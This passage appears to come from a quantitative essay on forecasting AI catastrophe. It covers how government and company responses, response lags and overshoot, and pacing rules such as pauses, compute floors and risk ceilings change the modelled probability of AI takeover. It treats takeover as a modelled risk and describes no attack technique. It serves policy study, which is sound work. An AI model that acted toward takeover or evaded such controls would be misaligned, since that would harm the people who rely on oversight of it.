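Carlsmith warns about this mistake, noting that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The superforecasters may have made it too. The product of their medians is about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave for the whole argument. Some of that gap could be an artefact, since a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. The correlation could also work in the other direction. A trillion-dollar failure would be a very strong warning, and governments might respond with measures they would never have considered before.

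Forecasters can also count one correction twice. Suppose premises 4 and 5 would be 90 and 80 percent likely without any response, and there is an even chance of a treaty that prevents all large failures. The chance of disempowerment is then half of 72 percent, or 36 percent. A forecaster who halves both premises because of the treaty multiplies 45 percent by 40 percent and gets 18 percent. Only premise 4 should be halved, because if a trillion-dollar failure has already happened, the treaty did not prevent it. Carlsmith gives credit for liability before deployment, reactions to early warnings and recovery after major damage, which may be three separate responses or the same slow one.

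Averages are misleading when the response is likely to be either nearly complete or nearly absent. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at five levels of political will. The estimate is 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. The three levels in between are a lead of one to three years secured by the US government, a lead of a few months held by one company, and a small safety team inside a company that otherwise takes little interest in safety.

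Greenblatt's estimates of the probability of takeover are 7 percent at one extreme and 75 percent at the other. If these were the only cases and were equally likely, the average would be 41 percent, which is wrong for both. Once it becomes clear whether governments will cooperate, forecasters should switch to the estimate for that case, but those who recorded only the average can't tell how far to move.

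### Estimates that separate the response

Forecasters have asked about policy separately since at least 2023, when the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, held a workshop on it. One question was how policies on computer hardware would change the number of organisations at the forefront of AI. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus advised against treating the results as authoritative.

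Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came closer to measuring how well experts expect safeguards to work. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert's baseline was 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the restrictions, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about 89 percent of the added risk.

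The question assumed that the safeguards were already in place, so the answers don't account for any delay in adopting them. In the same study, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A government that had timed its safeguards to this forecast would have adopted them about five years too late for that capability.

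Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks under two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, a much lower bar than Carlsmith's. The average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent without new measures and 12 percent with them. For competition between developers or states, it was 16.6 percent without them and 7 percent with them. If those averages are treated as single forecasts, the measures remove roughly 47 percent of the cumulative hazard from dangerous capabilities and 60 percent of that from competition.

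Each of those percentages still combines the measures' efficacy with their timing. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policy packages. For example, one expert may have pictured a licensing law in 2026 and another voluntary standards in 2029.

Both studies take the response as given. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how likely one is, giving a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, with even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. That implies roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035.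 The panel therefore seems to expect governments to restrict AI systems because of their capabilities before a major disaster occurs.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found much less optimism about larger measures. Their 24 American experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and grew more sceptical about most kinds of measure over three rounds of questions. These results are compatible because blocking one release is a far smaller step than comprehensive federal regulation. But a forecaster who used 50 percent as the chance that "government responds" would be badly wrong if "responds" meant comprehensive regulation in their model. The definition can also be too narrow. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did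 not count as a restriction for the panel's question because the models had already been released.

Other surveys describe society's response in only a word or two. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) took a question about human extinction or disempowerment from an earlier survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The event's audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. The added word is one possible reason for the difference, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and more than two years had passed since the earlier survey, so nobody can tell how much the word contributed.

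### The case for a single number

A single conditional probability can, in principle, cover every form of response. If the forms are numbered i,

P(premise 5) = Σ P(form i) × P(premise 5 | form i),

with every term conditional on the earlier premises. Someone who has thought about steps, curves and delays can do this sum roughly in their head and report the answer. It takes one question to elicit, and it doesn't require anyone to supply a trigger and a lag that nobody has measured. A detailed response function can make a guess look like a measurement.

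Splitting the response into more premises can also bias the estimate downward. Carlsmith points out that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. A three-premise version of the argument (65, 35 and 20 percent) also comes to about 5 percent, with the 20 percent covering everything that happens after deployment. This match only weakly confirms the estimate, since Carlsmith had made the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six premises.

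*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful. Carlsmith's more modest defence is that rough numbers communicate a view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people find out where they disagree. The reviews support this, because only the separate figures for premises 4 and 5 show that the superforecasters' low total came from the later steps.

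The single number relies on forecasters considering the different forms of response, and a percentage alone doesn't show whether they did. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios, including what people do to limit the damage, and that insurance underwriters then independently estimate the probabilities and losses. A simpler remedy is to ask forecasters for the probability of premise 5 at two speeds of progress. A forecaster might answer 20 percent for a slow crossing and 60 percent for a fast one, and think the two equally likely, which gives Carlsmith's 40 percent. If new evidence makes the fast crossing three times as likely as the slow one, the forecaster's estimate for premise 5 rises to 50 percent as the timeline is updated.

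## The theory of delayed feedback, overshoot and oscillation

A government that tightens its rules when harm rises may also loosen them when harm falls. If its information is old, it keeps tightening after the problem has gone, then keeps loosening while a new one grows. Engineers call this *delayed feedback*, and a short equation shows whether the resulting swings die out or grow.

### Why a late correction overshoots

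Let u be the gap between the current amount of harm and the amount a regulator is aiming for. The regulator closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size L months ago, which is the latest figure available:

du/dt = -b × u(t - L).

Here b is the strength of the correction. With no lag, the gap shrinks smoothly to zero.

Suppose that b is 0.25 a month, the lag is four months, and the gap has stood at 1 for some time when the regulator starts to act. For four months the regulator responds to the old gap of 1, and the true gap, u, falls steadily to zero. The regulator's figures still show a gap for the next four months, so the correction continues and u reaches -0.5 in month 8. The regulator then eases off, again too late, and u climbs to 0.24 before falling again. Each swing is about half the size of the one before.

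With an eight-month lag, the same correction moves the gap from 1 to -1.5 and then to 2.1, and the swings keep growing.

At the boundary between these two cases, the swings keep the same size, so u = cos(ωt) for some frequency ω. Putting this into the equation gives

-ω sin(ωt) = -b × [cos(ωt) cos(ωL) + sin(ωt) sin(ωL)].

Both sides agree at every moment only if cos(ωL) = 0 and ω = b sin(ωL). The first solution is ωL = π/2 with ω = b, so the boundary is

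bL = π/2, or about 1.57.

A full cycle then takes 2π/ω, or four times the lag. The regulator's figures are therefore a quarter of a cycle old, so the correction is strongest just as the true gap passes through zero.

| Strength × lag (bL) | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 (1/e) | Closes without overshooting |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | Overshoots, in swings that die out |
| 1.57 | Swings by the same amount forever |
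| Above 1.57 | Swings by more each time |

With a correction strength of b = 0.25, overshoot begins once the lag reaches 1.5 months, and the swings start to grow once it reaches 6.3 months. Doubling the correction strength halves both thresholds, so a regulator that gets information slowly may do better with a gentler correction.

Mathematicians call this the Hayes equation and worked out its stability limit decades ago. In *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022) derived the same equation for epidemic restrictions that tighten in proportion to the spread of infection some days earlier. Near the balance point, these restrictions are stable only if the lag is shorter than 1.57 times the average infectious period.

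The limit depends on the whole response arriving after one fixed lag. Galante and colleagues show that if the lags instead follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones, the balance is always stable, although the system can still overshoot it. If there is also a minimum lag, the limit applies again. Companies and legislatures respond to AI with very different lags, so endless swings are less likely than they would be if the whole response depended on one law.

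### Overshoot in human decisions

The engineer Jay Forrester brought feedback theory into management with his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*. The book combined feedback models with computer simulation to analyse policy (Lane, 2022, *Fons et origo*). It gave rise to system dynamics, a field that studies how delays and feedback loops produce growth, overshoot and cycles.

Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, tested whether people create such cycles themselves. Participants ran the stages of a simulated beer supply chain in which stock arrived some time after they ordered it. Customer demand changed only once, rising from four cases a round to eight. Orders and stocks still swung widely, largely because participants gave too little weight to stock they had ordered but not yet received.

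A regulator can overshoot by responding to this year's accident figures without allowing for rules that have passed but are not yet in force. Allowing for those rules could remove much of the overshoot, but only if the regulator knew how well they would work, which is mostly unknown for AI.

### Sharp responses tolerate less delay

Itkin's S-shaped response to deviant behaviour leads to the same equation. In Itkin's model, x is the share of a population that deviates, a is the net benefit of deviating and C is the cost of punishment. The probability of punishment, p, depends on the share of deviants L time units ago:

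dx/dt = x(1 - x) × [a - C × p(x(t - L))], where p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-k(x - m))).

As before, k is the sharpness of the S-curve and m its midpoint. Deviance spreads while its benefit exceeds the expected punishment. The two balance at the share x* where p(x*) = a/C, which is

x* = m + (1/k) × ln(a / (C - a)).

Close to this balance, the gap u = x - x* follows the delay equation. Its strength b is C × x*(1 - x*) times the slope of the S-curve at x*. That slope is k × (a/C) × (1 - a/C), so

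b = k × a × (1 - a/C) × x*(1 - x*).

Setting bL = π/2 gives the critical delay:

L_c = π / (2 × k × a × (1 - a/C) × x*(1 - x*)).

The table shows the result for a = 0.3, C = 1 and m = 0.5.

| Sharpness k | Balance x* | Strength b | Critical delay (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 5.25 | 0.3 |

As k grows, the S-curve approaches a step and the critical delay approaches zero. With a pure step, the share of deviants, x, therefore oscillates forever at any positive lag, but the swings may be small. Below the trigger, ln(x/(1 - x)) rises at the rate a, and above it, it falls at the rate C - a. Because of the lag L, it overshoots the trigger by aL on the way up and by (C - a)L on the way down. With a lag of 1, the share of deviants swings between 33 and 57 percent. With a lag of 0.1, it stays between 48 and 51 percent, which is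 close enough to stable for most purposes.

The delay equation also exaggerates what happens beyond the limit, because it is valid only near the balance point. Itkin proves that in the full model the swings settle at a fixed size for every S-curve that has a balance point.

### The simulation

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. In each of 500 steps, every agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and radical behaviour brings the highest reward unless the institution punishes it. The simulation compares three kinds of agent. Fixed-policy agents choose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents follow a threshold rule and have no memory, so they turn radical as soon as the institution's alarm is low. Learning agents keep a running estimate of the reward from each action, taking past punishments into account.

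The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway", with k = 10.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" here means large but bounded swings. A run counts as runaway if the radical share passes 40 percent at any point in its second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30 percent. The model contains no AI catastrophe, no hazard rate and nothing irreversible. Raising the cut-off from 30 to 50 percent lowers the percentage of runs counted as runaway from 100 to 64 for reactive agents at a delay of 20, although the order of the three types stays the same.

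Fixed-policy agents are designed to ignore the institution, so there is no feedback loop to cause oscillation. Of the other two types, learning agents are probably closer to AI companies. They remember past punishment, which keeps them from exploiting every lull in enforcement, and companies presumably remember penalties too.

Sharpness matters in both the equation and the simulation. With a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate among learning agents rises from 16 percent at k = 3 to 52 percent at k = 10 and 64 percent at k = 40. Itkin concludes that institutions should prefer gradual responses over sharp thresholds.

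### Lockdowns as trigger rules

Epidemic restrictions are a real example of trigger rules with a lag. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) fitted a model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom, where governments imposed lockdowns in large steps. Newly reported cases kept rising for 9 to 12 days after a lockdown. The number of people ill peaked at 8 times its level at the trigger in Italy and 10 times in France.

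Growth during the lag explains only part of this overshoot. Italian cases had been doubling every 5.2 days, so a nine-day lag accounts for a factor of 3.3. Most of the rest arose because people stayed ill for about a month, so new patients joined those who had not yet recovered. Dangerous AI models already in use when a rule takes effect would add to the overshoot in a similar way. Casella concludes from the Italian figure that a lockdown has to start when the number of patients reaches an eighth of what hospitals can treat.

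Holding a growing epidemic steady is harder than suppressing it. Adding growth at a rate r to the delay equation gives

du/dt = r × u(t) - b × u(t - L),

and no value of b can stabilise this if L is longer than 1/r, or 1.44 doubling times. With a reasonable margin for error, Casella puts the limit at less than a quarter of a doubling time. If harm from AI doubled every six months, these limits would be about nine months and six weeks. Few legislatures pass a major law in nine months, so a government in that position would have to suppress the harm outright, because it could not fine-tune it.

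*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the four-stage alert system that Austin, Texas, ran from May 2020. The stage depended on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. In the version optimised in October 2020, the three stricter stages began at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. Restrictions loosened when admissions fell back below the same thresholds, and each stage lasted at least two weeks.

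That month, local hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, and the designers concluded that the two strictest stages should start earlier. City leaders delayed announcing the change until admissions were rising, to avoid losing public trust. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December. The number of intensive-care patients peaked 20 days later, on 12 January, at just under 200, so the overshoot used up almost the whole safety margin. The city relaxed to the next stage on 9 February.

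Yang and colleagues also compared alternative rules in 300 simulated epidemics each.

| Rule | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, hospital admissions | 2.7% | 14 |
| Two stages, hospital admissions | 1.7% | 65 |
| Four stages, share of intensive-care beds in use (based on France's rule) | 38% | 39 |

Intensive-care occupancy is a later signal than admissions, and relying on it in the simulation led to more risk and a longer lockdown. The two-stage rule, the closest to a single step, kept the risk low only by locking the city down for more than four times as long.

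Austin's experience covers one winter in one city, has no control group, and shows an overshoot but not a repeating cycle. Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching*, argue that threshold rules can still cause further waves of infection, because the data are uncertain and hospitalisations may lag infections by several weeks. They propose a fixed weekly schedule instead, such as one working day followed by six days of lockdown, which officials would adjust only slowly using averaged data. Because the day-to-day switching does not depend on measurements, old data cannot set off a cycle. A speed limit on AI development, set in advance, would have the same advantage.

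### Survivable harm and irreversible harm

Most applications of this theory to AI policy have been verbal. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that delayed effects and irreversible paths make the timing of AI regulation as important as its content, but offers no model for calculating a lag.

Oscillation is a concern for harms that society survives, such as fraud or cyberattacks. A government might impose strict rules after a scandal and then loosen them after a few quiet years, even though the rules caused the quiet. Voters may widen these swings if they turn against whatever policy has recently been strengthened. If the underlying hazard keeps growing, each loosening is more dangerous than the last. For example, if the hazard doubles every year and a full cycle takes four years, the second loosening exposes people to 16 times the hazard of the first.

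An estimate of catastrophe over a few years may cover too short a period for a full cycle. A cycle takes about four times as long as the lag, so a one-year lag implies a cycle of roughly four years, longer than the three-year hazard path in the earlier calculation. Only the first overshoot fits into those three years, and the earlier figures for a 12-month lag already include its effect.

Over longer periods, swings in the hazard rate moderately raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. Suppose a steady response would hold the hazard rate at a level that gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rate instead swings smoothly between half and double that level, its average is 12 percent higher, because the rises above the level are larger than the falls below it. The probability then increases to 54 percent. Swings between a quarter and four times the level increase it to 66 percent.

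The delay equation leaves out irreversibility, since u can always return to zero. *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (Shu and Fu, 2023) includes it in a model of a forest that declines while people respond to the past ten years of warming. In some simulations, forest cover and public effort are still oscillating after 200 years. In others, everyone eventually makes the effort, but the forest dies anyway. An AI catastrophe during the first overshoot would be like the second outcome, because no later correction could undo it.

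Itkin's preference for gradual responses therefore applies mainly to harms that can recur. When the first overshoot could be fatal, starting early matters more than responding gradually, as in the earlier hazard calculation. The trigger also has to allow for the overshoot. If the danger could grow eightfold after the response is triggered, as illness did in Italy, the trigger should be set at an eighth of the highest level that society can survive.

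## Simulations that compare rules for slowing frontier AI

A rule for slowing AI development can use settings that regulators fix in advance, or it can respond to measured danger. Gan simulated both kinds in one model and calculated the probability of catastrophe under each. Gan took the rules and the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That work appeared in August 2026, about a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI.

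### Four proposals and an example

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers. Compute floors would reserve minimum shares of compute for certain uses, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. A lag on research models would let companies use an AI in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company and the government would cap it, for example at a 1 percent chance per month of existential catastrophe.

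The AI Futures Project illustrates the ceiling with a *takeoff period* that begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, which the ceiling reduces to about 40 percent. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or about 1 percent per company per month when spread over 18 months and three companies.

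Competition with China limits how long the delay can last. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling, provided that the government can run it well. Compute floors add most of their extra time early in takeoff, when AI is relatively weak, but the project considers extra time more valuable later, because the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. The ceiling also rewards precautions other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves. However, it depends on judgement, so companies will press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it dislikes.

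### How the simulation works

Gan models one company's compute through takeoff. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. At full speed, the company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^(1/2),

where x is the share of compute in capability research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed.

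Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The hazard rate is

h = [state(F) + step(F) × dF/dt] × e^(-S).

Here state(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and step(F) is the step hazard per unit of further progress. Adding 0.69 to S halves both. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of compute adds 0.086 to S, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Additional compute has diminishing returns, so a company that moved all its compute into safety research would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

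Gan derives that 8.3 percent, which no one has measured, from the AI Futures Project's 40 percent by treating the ceiling in the example as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. Waiting adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, and the knowledge from that year multiplies the full-speed total of 1.386 by 0.356. The sum is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk. Because the value of a year's delay is an input, the simulation can't test it, but it can show how much of that value a given rule captures.

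### Fixed settings compared with a ceiling

Gan sets each rule to delay any level of capability by at most about 12 months. The compute floors cut capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and raise safety research to 25 percent. A "pause with safety" stops capability research for a year, starting in month 1.5, and moves its compute to safety research. The lag rule makes researchers use the model from 21 months earlier. All three rules stay the same however dangerous AI turns out to be.

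The ceiling is a response function whose signal is the hazard rate itself. Its trigger is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Above the trigger, the company slows down just enough to return to the ceiling and moves the freed compute into safety research. If h0 is the hazard rate it would otherwise have, the fraction removed is

r = 1 - 0.0492/h0,

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. There is no lag. The formula holds only while state hazard alone stays below the ceiling, since slowing down cannot reduce the danger of a model that already exists.

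Gan then compared the rules under ten versions of how safety research works, adjusting each rule in each version so that it used a year of delay. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in all ten. The table gives the change in this probability, in percentage points.

| Version of safety research | Compute floors | Pause with safety | Risk ceiling | Lag on research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
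| Main scenario | -58.6 | -54.8 | -10.5 | -6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | -15.3 | -20.8 | +24.5 | +12.1 |
| Half as productive | -34.7 | -35.0 | +20.8 | +6.4 |
| 1.5 times as productive | -68.1 | -65.5 | -60.1 | -20.3 |
| Productivity triples as AI improves | -63.2 | -55.3 | -65.0 | -18.9 |
| Half of the knowledge stops applying as AI improves | -47.2 | -41.9 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Learning grows with the amount of safety compute | -70.9 | -67.8 | -73.7 | -36.0 |
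| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | -58.6 | -48.7 | +23.9 | -6.8 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | -60.3 | -54.3 | -19.8 | -12.4 |
| State hazard continues in full after takeoff | -64.3 | -55.5 | -52.3 | -29.8 |

Compute floors lower the probability by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety lowers it by 21 to 68. A pause of the same length lowers it by only 6 to 17 points if the company sends all compute to customers. The ceiling's effect ranges from raising the probability by about 24 points to lowering it by 74, and the lag's from raising it by 12 to lowering it by 36.

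In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent under the ceiling and 16.4 percent under the floors. The ceiling keeps the hazard rate within the limit but doesn't restrict how long the company stays at that rate. At full speed, the company reaches the ceiling in month 13.1, when the cumulative hazard is 0.20. It then spends almost 17 months at 0.0492 a month, which adds 0.83 and brings the total to about 1.035, or a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Compute floors use much more of the year early in takeoff, when waiting is safer, and they support extra safety research throughout.

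The AI Futures Project's argument for late delay holds up in two of the ten versions. If better AI makes safety research three times as productive, the ceiling does slightly better than the floors. The ceiling also does slightly better if learning depends on the amount of safety compute, which keeps growing, rather than on its share of the total. The floors do better in the other eight versions, by a wide margin in most. Anyone choosing between the two rules therefore needs to estimate how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves.

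### When safety research achieves nothing

If S stays at zero and the company never pauses, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ state(F) × (months per unit of capability at F) dF + ∫ step(F) dF.

Speed affects only the first integral. Compute floors lengthen the time spent at every level, so they raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The lag raises it by 16.8 percentage points because most of the time it adds comes near the end, when state hazard is highest.

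A year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company afterwards moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's figures, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster finish removes 0.201. A later pause is worse because the company waits with a more dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

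Many people expect the opposite because of a *compute overhang*, the unused computing power that accumulates while development is on hold. The AI Futures Project warns that this overhang could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends. The two views differ over step hazard. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast gains are more dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to test each model, catching up could add more risk than it removes. Gan acknowledges this possibility, but the simulation provides no evidence for or against it.

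### How productive safety research has to be

The main unknown in the model is how productive safety research is. Under a rule with fixed settings, productivity affects the risk but not the dates when capabilities arrive. Under a ceiling, it also affects the delay. A ceiling of 0.0492 delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In either case, a rival who needs a year to catch up would overtake long before the delay ended.

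Gan therefore asks when a regulator can promise both this ceiling and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To lower that to the ceiling, S must reach ln(2.82/0.0492), or about 4.05. If all compute goes to safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

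A workable plan needs higher productivity, because developing AI also takes compute. In Gan's plan, the company does only safety research for 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and put the rest into safety. The plan works if productivity is above 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether some other rule would succeed. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the two bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59.

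The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2 percent chance at the assumed value. With the same ceiling and maximum delay, the company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling faces a 64.5 percent chance at the assumed value. Most of the plan's benefit thus comes from doing safety research before the hazard rises. The plan leaves customers without service for 30 months, which loses 13 percent of the value of services over five years. If a regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety research loses 4.1 percent of that value and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

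Whether a ceiling raises or lowers risk can depend on how a modeller handles low productivity in safety research. If safety research is half as productive as assumed but unprotected models are just as dangerous, full-speed risk is 93.5 percent and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. If the modeller instead holds full-speed risk at 75 percent, which implies that unprotected models are less dangerous, the same ceiling raises it to 81.6 percent. A forecaster who adjusts a simulation to match a chosen headline probability is holding full-speed risk fixed, and may not realise that this can decide whether the ceiling appears to help.

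### When a pause has to start

In the main scenario, a one-year pause with safety research works best at the start of takeoff, when it lowers the probability by 60 percentage points if the company then resumes at the full-speed pace. Gan also considered a less favourable case where, as AI improves, research becomes three times as productive but half of the early knowledge stops applying. The table shows when the pause can start if the hazard rate must stay below a ceiling throughout.

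| Ceiling (hazard per month) | Start dates that work | Best start | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | None | None | None |
| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |

At 0.15 and 0.30, a pause can start too early, because a year of research is then less productive and part of it later stops applying, so it does not protect the final models well enough. A pause can also start too late, after the hazard rate has passed the ceiling. At 0.0492, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

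With a ceiling of 0.15, the window lasts only 2.3 months, so a government that noticed the right moment and took three months to act would miss it. Timing matters much less if the aim is only to lower the total risk. An immediate pause lowers the probability by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the best-timed one, so a government that can't time its response precisely loses little by acting early.

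### Late measurements and rival companies

The simulated ceiling depends on assessors knowing the hazard rate at every moment. Real assessors know far less. The AI Futures Project cites a recent risk report by the evaluator METR as a precedent, but notes that the report contains no quantitative estimate of risk.

Under the model's equations, the hazard rate at full speed passes the ceiling of 0.0492 in month 13.1. If the assessors' figures are three months old, the company won't start to slow down until month 16.1, when the rate is about 0.19, almost four times the ceiling. Half of this is state hazard, so the rate would still be about 0.09 after a complete halt, and safety research would need more than three months to bring it below the ceiling.

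The simulation also assumes that the company obeys. In a companion model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies race for a commercial prize. Each keeps the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

| What the companies do | Compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
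| All follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All follow the best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop in risk is about a quarter of the drop under the common rule.

Safety requirements can also make racing companies speed up. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the most that such audits might achieve by raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The simulated companies respond by putting 75 percent of their compute into capability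 research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4 percent. A forecaster who multiplies the effects of government and company responses, as if they were independent, would miss this reaction.

### Rival countries and mutual pauses

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival country that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. If both countries race, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If only the leading country restrains itself, the choice of rule matters even more than for a single company. A risk ceiling raises the global probability to 97 percent and a lag on research models raises it to 87 percent, because both slow the leader late in takeoff and give the rival time to catch up when AI is already highly capable. Compute floors that leave 5 percent for capability research lower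 it to 41 percent, and a 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 29 percent.

If both countries pause capability research and continue safety research, the pause can last longer without either losing its position.

| Global probability of catastrophe | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

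With the slower takeoff, most of the risk that remains after a 36-month pause comes from the follower, whose safety research is slower. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes takeoff, for example because its AI can then protect against the other country's. If the danger from the follower continues until it completes its own takeoff, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause in the faster scenario rises from 7 to 79 percent.

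The low figures also depend on both countries keeping the agreement. Compute grows during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it secretly resumes development on the first day, but less than six if it does so after two years. The other country then has less time to detect the breach and respond, so deterrence requires more intensive monitoring. In the main example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two governments after month 18.9, before either pause in the table would end. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8.

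### Lower estimates of the baseline risk

A 75 percent risk at full speed is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent, and repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The productivity bounds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard, to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 a month. If the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the rule would be far easier to meet but would limit risk much less.

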